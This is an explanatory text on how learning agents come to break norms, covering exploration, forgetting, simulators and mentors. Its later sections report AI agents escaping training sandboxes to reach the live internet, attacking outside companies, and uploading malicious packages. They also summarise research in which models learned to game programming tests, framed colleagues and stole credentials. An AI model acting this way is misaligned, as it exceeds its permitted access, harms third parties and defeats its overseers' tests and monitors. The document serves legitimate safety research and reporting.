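An agent that doesn't keep a list of possible worlds can decide when to ask by comparing its situation with earlier ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a new situation each round and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake in that round. They assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Following the advice for situation $x'$ in situation $x$, instead of the advice for $x$, changes the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, where $L$ is a constant.

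This is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, an agent might face a million rounds, with situations spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one tells the agent nothing about the other sections. With $L = 1$, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 0.000025. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the million rounds is then roughly 1 in 80,000.

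The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. An algorithm for this case keeps a set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times, and gives more weight to the candidates that agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever a candidate recommends an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar situation. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations make each remaining mistake unlikely to be catastrophic. As the number of rounds grows, both the agent's total extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

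Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that also has to earn rewards, in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. Over $T$ rounds, both the number of questions and the shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that acts for a million rounds would ask about 32,000 questions if situations had one feature, 100,000 if they had two and 530,000 if they had ten. These are worst-case bounds, and real problems may be easier. But a robot that consults the shopkeeper before every second step saves her little work.

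Local generalization suits norms poorly, for the same reason that Liaw and Plaut's smoothness assumption does. A robot that has learned to leave the shop with paid goods may treat the same doorway with unpaid goods as familiar and walk out without asking. The 2025 paper answers a similar objection with a medical example. If cancer risk jumped when a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 millimetres, a good description of the situation would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The same approach would work for payment, but somebody would have to ensure that the robot's measure of similarity reflects every fact that matters to a norm. The 2024 paper proves that, without an assumption like local generalization, no agent can avoid catastrophe while asking only rarely if every departure from the mentor's choice counts as a catastrophe.

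### Advisers who are slow, mistaken or divided

All these proofs assume that the adviser responds before the agent has to act. Saunders and colleagues estimate that people need at least a tenth of a second for each observation, which rules out tasks that are inherently fast. Researchers can slow down a game to give the adviser time, but they can't do this with traffic. Where the agent can afford to wait, it can hold back a doubtful action until somebody has reviewed it. But waiting can also break a norm. For example, a robot that stands in a shop's doorway until the shopkeeper answers may be blocking the exit.

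Even rare mistakes can make advice useless. Suppose the agent considers an experiment 1 per cent likely to be terrible, and its adviser gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. If she says that the experiment is terrible, the probability rises only to 50 per cent, because a false alarm is as likely as a true one. The expected value of one trial is then $0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 450$ points, so the agent goes ahead despite the warning. Neither answer would change its decision, so it gains nothing by asking. A single warning would stop this agent only if the adviser were wrong in no more than about one answer in 1,000.

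The theoretical agents depend on their advisers in different ways. Kosoy's adviser may choose poor actions most of the time, but the agent treats anything she might do as safe. If she steals once, the agent may therefore treat theft as permissible, as with the agent that Scheutz and Little trained on demonstrations. Plaut and colleagues measure success against the mentor, so an agent that breaks norms as often as she does meets their standard. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

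People may also be better at acting safely than at judging somebody else's actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions that is too complicated for them to ever carry out by accident. This favours letting the mentor act over asking them to approve the agent's plan. For example, the shopkeeper knows how to leave her shop honestly, but she may not realise that a particular arm movement will drop a packet into the robot's basket.

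Most of this work assumes a single adviser with consistent habits. Abel and colleagues list conflicts between teachers as an open problem and mention two possible solutions. One person could take responsibility for teaching the agent and for what it does, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them.

The effect of disagreement also depends on how the advisers take part. If two overseers can each block an action, the robot may do only what both allow. If each independently misses 1 violation in 100, both miss only 1 in 10,000, but the robot is also subject to both overseers' unnecessary blocks. If the robot instead delegates to whoever is on duty and treats them as one person, it may do anything that either of them would do. Suppose one is a cashier who always pays and the other is a manager who is allowed to take items home without paying. The robot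 would learn that leaving with unpaid goods is sometimes allowed, when only the manager is allowed to do it.

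## Why can an agent that has learned the norms break them after deployment?

An agent that has learned norms from penalties, examples or advice may still break them after deployment. The risk depends largely on whether its designers fix its policy at release or let it keep learning. Testers usually switch off learning and exploration before they count violations. If both are switched on after deployment, the agent follows a different policy from the one tested.

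Violations can return after deployment because the agent still explores, it meets situations that its training left out, the norms or penalties change, or it forgets what it learned. Fixing the agent's policy prevents exploration and forgetting, but new situations and new norms can still cause violations by any agent.

### Testing one policy and using another

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how much the two policies can differ. An agent has to cross a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

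Q-learning finds the path along the edge. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent steps over the edge with probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$ on each square next to the cliff. There are 11 such squares, counting the start, so the chance of a fall on one attempt is about

$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 24\%$$

That is roughly one fall for every three successful crossings. The agent has learned the best policy, but its score levels off at around −50 per episode.

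A related algorithm, SARSA, does better. It is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that each update uses.

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the agent takes next, even if it is random, so SARSA, unlike Q-learning, learns the value of the behaviour policy. A 2.5 per cent chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of 2.5 points per step, or about 25 points over the ten squares along the edge. A detour along the top row adds only 4 steps, so SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and scores around −25 per episode.

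With exploration switched off, neither agent would fall. Q-learning would score −13, and SARSA would score −17 if it took the top row. A tester who compared them this way would choose Q-learning, even though it falls far more often in use.

For the grocery robot, the edge of the cliff might be an aisle that runs past the exit. SARSA could teach the robot to pay before it goes that way, because one random step there would be theft. This works only where a safer route exists. In the earlier example where one of ten actions was forbidden in every state, SARSA would break the norm as often as Q-learning. SARSA also has to fall off the cliff before it learns to keep away from the edge. If the designers gradually reduce exploration to zero, both algorithms end up taking the route along the edge.

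Testers could leave exploration on and accept some violations during the test. But if learning is also on, the policy in use a month later will differ from the one they tested.

### New situations and new norms

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Mars rover in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Engineers can train it under conditions that resemble Mars, but it will meet terrain and weather they did not foresee, and its parts will wear out. Coursey and colleagues argue that the rover must adapt as it goes without damaging itself.

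An agent can also meet social situations that its training did not prepare it for. Suppose the grocery robot trained in shops that kept all their goods indoors, and learned that it may take anything it finds outside the door. If it then visits a shop with a crate of apples on the pavement, it will take apples. It will do so on every visit if its policy is fixed, but if it is still learning, it can stop once somebody penalises it.

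Changes in the norms have similar effects. If a shop starts to charge for bags that used to be free, both robots will take a bag without paying. The learner can find out about the charge from penalties, but the fixed robot will carry on until its designers replace its policy. If the shop drops a charge, a robot that never tries anything new will go on paying it. The ranked restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues let designers suspend a norm without retraining, but only if the agent has already learned it.

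Continued learning does harm when the norm still applies but the penalties stop. A simulator can penalise every theft, but a real shop may have nobody to do so. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case because the person who taught an agent its limits may not be around to judge each later decision.

Take the grocery robot after training with a 50-point penalty. Its table gives theft a value of −40 and paying a value of 8. In a shop without penalties, theft is worth 10. The robot still picks the worse of its two options on 5 per cent of trips, and its learning rate is 0.1, so after $n$ thefts the entry for theft is

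$$10 - 50 \times 0.9^n$$

This passes 8 at the 31st theft, after about 620 trips. From then on, the robot steals on 95 per cent of its trips. A penalty of 500 points in training would have delayed this only until the 53rd theft, after about 1,060 trips. With learning switched off, the same robot would keep its old values and keep paying.

### Forgetting disasters

Unlike a lookup table, a neural network can forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things, as happened to the Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues trained. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that this forgetting can undo an agent's good conduct.

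Deep Q-networks learn from a store of past experiences. An agent that has learned to avoid disasters stops adding examples of them to the store. If the store holds the latest 10,000 steps and an episode lasts 100, the last example disappears after 100 episodes without a disaster. Nothing then stops the agent from drifting back to the old mistake, however large the penalty was. Keeping every experience only slows the process, because disasters make up an ever smaller share of the total.

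Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show this. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more, but a player who passes either end falls off and the game ends. A good policy only has to go left above a certain point and right below it. The network soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training it collapsed into always going right. In a second game, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failures.

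The hill is dangerous because the reward rises all the way to the edge. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that receives better feedback the closer it shaves. Rewards often rise in the same way toward the limit a norm sets, as when a driver gains by going faster right up to the speed limit and beyond.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a disaster within a set number of steps. After each disaster, the agent copies the steps that led up to it into a separate store and never deletes them. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare disasters have become. The agent then subtracts the estimated danger from the value it is learning towards:

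$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On the cart, when the second network warned only of the last five moves, the warning came too late for the agent to save the pole, and some runs included many failures. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the warning to 20 moves, and these agents far outperformed the ordinary ones.

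The results were less uniform on Atari games, where losing a life counted as a disaster. In *Asteroids*, intrinsic fear reduced the number of disasters and raised the score. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed, while an agent with intrinsic fear quickly learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more but died about as often as the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that it had learned to trade lives for points, much as the Road Runner agent did in the work of Saunders and colleagues.

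They also tried a simpler fix, showing the ordinary network its past disasters more often, but this brought no improvement. They think the agent needs to recognise the danger zone around each disaster as well as remember the disaster itself.

Fear can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $p$ of its time in danger states, Lipton and colleagues prove that the average reward falls by at most $\lambda p$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the fear. If the share is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005 with the strength of 0.5 that they used for the Atari games. With the strength of 40 that they used on the hill, the bound is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward per step is 1.

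Intrinsic fear prevents repeated disasters but not the first ones, because it learns from those. It also requires a person or detector to recognise a disaster after it happens. If thefts in a shop went unnoticed, the second network would have no examples to learn from.

### Forgetting when conditions change

Later work has looked at agents whose surroundings change while they learn. Coursey and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged robot that had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, they removed one of its legs or put it back. A robot that forgets has to relearn how to run on two legs each time they put the leg back.

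They compared ordinary PPO with CPO, the method that tries to keep each update within the limit, and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy for forgetting. EWC estimates how important each parameter $\theta_i$ of the network was in earlier conditions, and adds a penalty for changing it:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value and $F_i$ the importance. The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, also subtracts 5 points of reward for each unit of cost. Averages over five runs were:

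| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Forgetting here is the reward that the robot loses between leaving a condition and returning to it, relative to the range of its rewards. CPO kept the cost low but forgot the most, while PPO with EWC had 13 times the cost of CPO. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) had reported the same contrast between these two methods, also on simulated robots with missing joints. In the 2026 results, however, PPO forgot no more without EWC than with it, so the contrast may arise more because CPO forgets a lot than because EWC prevents forgetting.

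Safe EWC did badly on a harder test, although it looks like the best compromise in the table. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee in the way. Ordinary PPO succeeded 89 per cent of the time and Safe EWC only 14 per cent. Safe EWC's cost was less than a quarter of PPO's, but an arm that rarely finishes its task may have fewer chances to hit the mug. Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to prevent both forgetting and violations.

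These figures measure how much the agents forgot their tasks, not how much they forgot a norm. The speed limit never changed, and a robot seldom exceeds it after forgetting how to run. The agents also received the information that EWC requires about when their conditions changed, and the researchers treated the limit as one that the agent should meet on average. They note that an agent that must never break a norm could not be allowed to forget the relevant behaviour at all.

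### Should the agent stop learning?

Some agents keep learning after deployment. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers were increasingly deploying systems that learn from feedback on their own actions, and film recommendation and online advertising are well-studied examples. There is less research on how to keep such systems within norms. Coursey and colleagues found only a few recent studies of agents that must stay safe while they adapt, and they ran their own tests in simulation. In machine ethics, Vishwanath and colleagues found that only some of the work that treats ethics as a constraint also requires compliance during training.

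A deployer who wants predictable behavior can switch off learning and exploration at release. Forgetting and random moves then cause no further violations, and earlier test results remain valid as long as the surroundings stay the same. However, the agent can no longer correct its mistakes, so the robot that takes apples from the pavement will keep taking them.

Learning offline can recover some of that loss. The agent works with a fixed policy and keeps a log, and the designers train a copy on the log and deploy it only after it passes its own tests. Retraining can still cause forgetting, but the tests can catch it if they include the rare situations where disasters happen. The old policy stays in use between releases, so a robot that updates once a month may break a new norm for a month.

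Logs also contain little information about actions the agent seldom took. Designers can estimate how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to the logged episodes that resemble it. Suppose the old policy chose an action 5 per cent of the time and the new one always chooses it. Each logged episode with that action then counts 20 times. If the new policy takes three such actions in a row, only one logged episode in 8,000 matches it. That episode counts 8,000 times, so whether it includes a theft could decide the whole estimate. If the old policy never took the action, designers cannot learn from the log what would have happened. A robot that has always gone to the till is then in the same position as the robot with the two shops, however long its log.

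### Exploring within learned limits

In the work of Balakrishnan and colleagues, the agent keeps learning from rewards while it follows limits it learned beforehand. Their main example is a system that recommends films to a family. In the first phase, the agent proposes films and a teacher tells it which ones are allowed for which viewers. A wrong proposal harms nobody, because it is only a question to the teacher. In the second phase, the agent makes real recommendations and learns from the viewers' ratings, but nobody tells it whether a film was allowed.

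For each option, the agent combines its estimate $\tilde r$ of the reward with its estimate $\tilde e$ of whether the option is allowed, and picks the highest total:

$$\sigma\, \tilde r + (1-\sigma)\, \tilde e$$

The designer chooses $\sigma$, which makes the agent follow only the limits at 0 and only the rewards at 1. The agent explores by drawing each estimate at random from the range it still considers plausible, so it experiments less as it becomes more certain.

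The researchers tested this on real film ratings, with invented ages for the viewers and invented rules about which genres suit which age. The average numbers of forbidden recommendations out of 50,000 were:

| Weight on reward ($\sigma$) | After 5,000 teaching examples | After 100,000 teaching examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 258 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 646 | 212 |
| 0.75 | 3,045 | 2,417 |
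| 1 | 24,155 | 27,654 |

More teaching removed the violations when the weight on reward, $\sigma$, was 0.25, but few of those when it was 0.75. This follows from the formula, which ranks a forbidden film above an allowed one if $\sigma$ times its advantage in reward exceeds $1-\sigma$ times its disadvantage in permissibility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the disadvantage is 1 for an agent that has learned the rules perfectly. With $\sigma = 0.25$, no reward is large enough to outweigh that disadvantage, so all violations come from gaps in what the agent learned. With $\sigma = 0.75$, an advantage of more than one third is enough, so the agent will recommend a film it has learned is forbidden if it predicts that the viewer will like it much more than the allowed ones.

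The choice of teaching examples also mattered. The figures above come from an agent that proposed films at random in the first phase. When the agent instead favoured films that it already predicted were allowed, it made 542 forbidden recommendations after 100,000 examples with $\sigma = 0.25$, which Balakrishnan and colleagues call surprising. This is probably because such an agent soon stops proposing films that it predicts are forbidden, and so learns less about the boundary between allowed and forbidden films.

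A second test used patient data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug that is hard to dose. The agent earned rewards for correct doses, but the researchers added a rule against giving the drug to patients with two invented characteristics, which would make it badly reduce their quality of life. The agent could comply only by giving up reward. With 50,000 teaching examples and $\sigma = 0.25$, it broke the rule in about 1,500 of 20,000 decisions, or about 7.5 per cent, which is hardly tolerable for prescriptions.

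Since the limits don't change in the second phase, the agent cannot forget them while it learns from ratings, and they don't weaken when the teacher's feedback ends. For the same reason, the agent cannot correct a limit it learned wrongly or notice that a norm has changed. The researchers suggest letting the agent ask the teacher more questions after deployment.

### Keeping a filter in place

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested an agent that applied an explicit list of rules as a filter. It never broke a rule in either the film test or the warfarin test. On films, its reward fell short of the best possible by 0.229 per recommendation, compared with 0.222 for the agent that had learned the rules from 100,000 examples and also complied perfectly. With a correct list of rules, the filter therefore achieved the same compliance and almost the same reward without a teaching phase.

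A filter suits an agent that goes on learning, since it can stop a forbidden action whether the agent chose it at random, because it had forgotten the norm, or for a reward. When a norm changes, the deployer can update the filter's rule before an agent breaks the new norm. But a rule against leaving a shop with unpaid goods won't stop the agent from taking the apples on the pavement unless the filter treats the pavement as part of the shop. A learning agent can discover such a gap and exploit it, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner, whereas a fixed agent will exploit it only if its policy already leads there.

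The filter also keeps the agent from learning that a rule has lapsed. If the parents decide that their children are old enough for horror films, they will have to change the list themselves, because the agent can never recommend a horror film to test whether the rule still applies.

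## Can violations be confined to training?

If a learning agent is bound to break norms, its designers can at least choose where it does so. A common proposal is to train the agent in a simulator, fix its policy, and only then deploy it among people. Much of the research on safe learning, including work by Wagner and colleagues, assumes this kind of arrangement.

The grocery robot could steal 10,000 chickens in a simulator and then pay for every real one, without causing any shopkeeper a loss or giving anyone grounds for complaint. This works only if the robot's actions have no effect outside the simulator and what it learned there is still right in a real shop.

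### What a simulator leaves out

An agent can commit its first violation harmlessly in a simulator, but the simulator penalises only the violations that its designers thought of. In the example of the two shops, the designers would have to know that shop A sells its food before the simulator could teach the robot to pay there.

Social norms are harder to simulate than walls and floors, because many of them depend on how people react. Ray and colleagues expected developers to train more agents in the real world for this reason. For example, a robot near a shop's exit may or may not be blocking it, depending on how many customers want to leave and whether they can squeeze past or have to ask it to move. If the simulated customers always walk around the robot, the robot never incurs a penalty for standing there. Real customers also react to the robot itself, in ways that recordings from shops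 without robots don't show. Some will keep their distance, some children will try to ride on it, and all of them may behave differently once they are used to it.

Even small errors add up over a long task. Suppose that at each step the simulated shop and the real one produce the same result with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that a real trip of $H$ steps departs from the simulated one is then at most

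$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 9.5 per cent. A robot that never stole in the simulator could therefore steal on nearly one real trip in ten, even though the simulator was accurate 99.9 per cent of the time.

That calculation applies to a policy fixed in advance. A robot that learns in the simulator can do worse, because it is rewarded for finding the errors. For example, a simulated shopping centre might have 100 exits, one of which has no theft penalty because of a programming mistake. If that exit is no further away than the others, leaving through it without paying is worth 10 points and paying is worth 8, the robot will learn to steal there on every trip, even though only 1 per cent of the exits are faulty. The Road Runner agent similarly exploited a gap in the Blocker.

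A simulator can also be accurate and still teach the wrong rule. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. If every simulated shop has its till beside the door, the grocery robot might likewise learn to pass the till on its way out without learning to pay there.

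Designers can move the coin, or the till, from one episode to the next so that the agent doesn't learn the simpler rule, but they can vary only the features they suspect might mislead it. If they instead let the robot correct its remaining mistakes in a real shop, it is learning after release, and its violations are no longer confined to training.

### Training that reached the outside world

Companies that train language models to operate computers rely on another kind of separation. OpenAI, for example, runs some of its training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. Because the programs inside a sandbox are real, only its isolation protects other people's systems.

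On 20 September 2026, an agent got past the barrier to the live internet during a training run at OpenAI, according to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches turned up nothing useful, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked through the benchmark's data for the answer. It then reached a public chatbot on the live internet. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked about other ways to get online.

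According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work. Staff were then confused about whether the run should have stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced stricter procedures that required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). By that standard, the agent ran for about two hours too long.

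OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further for weaknesses. It also gave up training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

Asking a chatbot some questions is a minor breach, but the questions had reached somebody else's computer before any penalty was applied. Relying on penalizing an agent after it acts is harmless only in a sealed sandbox.

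Anthropic has also interrupted training, though as a precaution. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or leave the sandbox. An environment here is a training task together with the software that runs and scores it. When the report was published, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier.

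Anthropic uses different classifiers in training and in evaluations. It modified the training classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving can earn more reward by behaving well, or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses. During an evaluation the model isn't learning, so it can't learn to evade the monitor.

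OpenAI and Anthropic had both increased their precautions after incidents in evaluations, not in training. In July, OpenAI's agents left a sealed sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code, at what it called great cost and delay to its research. In the Anthropic cases, an outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions said there was no connection. Anthropic later identified four such incidents, involving four models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no others as severe.

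These incidents belong with the violations of finished agents, not with those committed in order to learn, because an evaluation tests a model without updating it. The most serious one also shows that the plan of letting an agent err in a simulation can fail if the agent mistakes the real world for one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

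An agent that treats harmful acts as acceptable in a simulation has an incentive to believe it is in one. Anthropic found examples of such biased reasoning in its training runs, but it is uncertain whether training produced the bias. The examples did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

### Breaking a norm the agent already knows

The grocery robot steals because its table contains no information about theft. Language models start reinforcement learning with information about many norms, which they get from the text they learn to predict in a first stage called pretraining.

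Models that know more norms should commit fewer violations from ignorance, but knowing a norm does not make a model follow it. Anthropic reports that in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen such behaviour through reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. On a programming task, the designers usually reward code that passes a set of automatic tests. A model can earn the full reward either by solving the problem or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their recent problems.

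Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an environment in which cheating was the only way to succeed. They took 103 programming problems and changed the tests so that correct solutions failed. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, with an algorithm called GRPO, which makes several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. In its usual form, the algorithm gives attempt $i$ the score

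$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a model cheats in one of eight attempts and earns 1 point, while the seven honest attempts earn nothing. Subtracting the mean (0.125) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.33) gives the cheating attempt a score of about 2.65 and each honest one about −0.38. This formula doesn't account for whether the model knew cheating was wrong. Once the model cheats in all eight attempts and earns 1 point each time, every score is 0 and the model stops changing. Jose and Stastny's reward hackers ended up cheating nearly 100 per cent of the time.

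Knowledge of norms offers some protection at the start of training, because a model that never cheats can't be rewarded for cheating. But this protection is weak, since a model that cheats on one attempt in 10,000 will cheat about ten times in 100,000 attempts, and each success makes the next more likely. Exploration is dangerous for the grocery robot because it can violate a norm before it is penalized, whereas a language model in a faulty environment isn't penalized at all.

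Instructions do not reliably prevent this either. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, described the available hacks to four models and told the models not to use them in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to use them under most training settings. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, added a prompt partway through training, after their models had learned to cheat. The prompt called such behaviour profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered. In the transcripts Yudelson and Ivanov read, the models never mentioned the prompt.

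### Does rewarded cheating change the finished model?

Rewarding one kind of violation may make a model more willing to commit others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The name comes from 2025 work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of insecure code and found that they then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Such a spread would be more serious than a habit of cheating only on programming tests, which developers could perhaps tolerate after throwing away the faulty tests.

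In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used programming environments from Anthropic's real training process where cheating was possible. Claude rarely discovered the cheats by itself, so the researchers described them in its instructions or in synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers added to the training text. They then rewarded the model for passing the programming tests and used six evaluations to check for other kinds of misconduct.

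Yudelson and Ivanov report that the cheating models did badly on all of them. According to Jose and Stastny, after the models learned to cheat, they pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, among other things. None of this had earned any reward in training.

Other groups have since tried to reproduce the result, with mixed success. Golechha and colleagues used openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and adapted the same six evaluations. In one of these, the model works for an investment firm and learns that its role will grow if another human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then invent a violation to frame somebody. The figures below are for Olmo models that had learned to cheat:

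| Model | Source of information about the cheats | Average misconduct over six evaluations | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

The averages depend on the last column. In the worst run, the 65 per cent for framing a colleague accounts for about 11 of the 12.8 points in the average. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appeared consistently but broader misconduct did not. Some of the misconduct also came from the documents, since two of the four models scored worse after reading them, before any reinforcement learning.

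Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating did not spread to other kinds of misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of programming environments without telling the models that cheats existed. Both models discovered cheats, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one. The models also cheated more in environments they had not been trained on. On the six evaluations of misconduct, they scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one it had already failed before training.

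Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the training environments taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, perhaps because the environments required so many different tricks. Synthetic documents may also matter, by teaching a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character. The researchers add that their training may have been too weak.

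Jose and Stastny found broader misconduct in models that learned to cheat. On a combined score of ten measures, ranging from 0 to 1, their ordinary cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that never learned to cheat. So the effect isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but cheating doesn't automatically lead to it.

The experiment closest to commercial practice suggests that the spread can take a narrower and more dangerous form. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments, all known to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key, in one case after it described the target as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same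 model before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

The model behaved well when there was no grader and nothing to gain. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, which MacDiarmid's models had done. Because it misbehaved to raise its score on the current task, its misconduct is hard to detect, and the researchers say that ordinary tests of behaviour would scarcely reveal it.

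Qi and colleagues consider their model a plausible example of what training could produce without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking, but it is probably an extreme example. Every environment in the experiment was hackable, whereas Anthropic's spring review flagged just over a tenth of its production environments, and some of those were merely broken. The attacks were also simulated, and another language model simulated the computer systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The company suspects that reward hacking contributed to its real incidents but does not claim it was the only cause.

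### Stopping the spread

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, three remedies worked in the November 2025 study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and using a technique called inoculation prompting.

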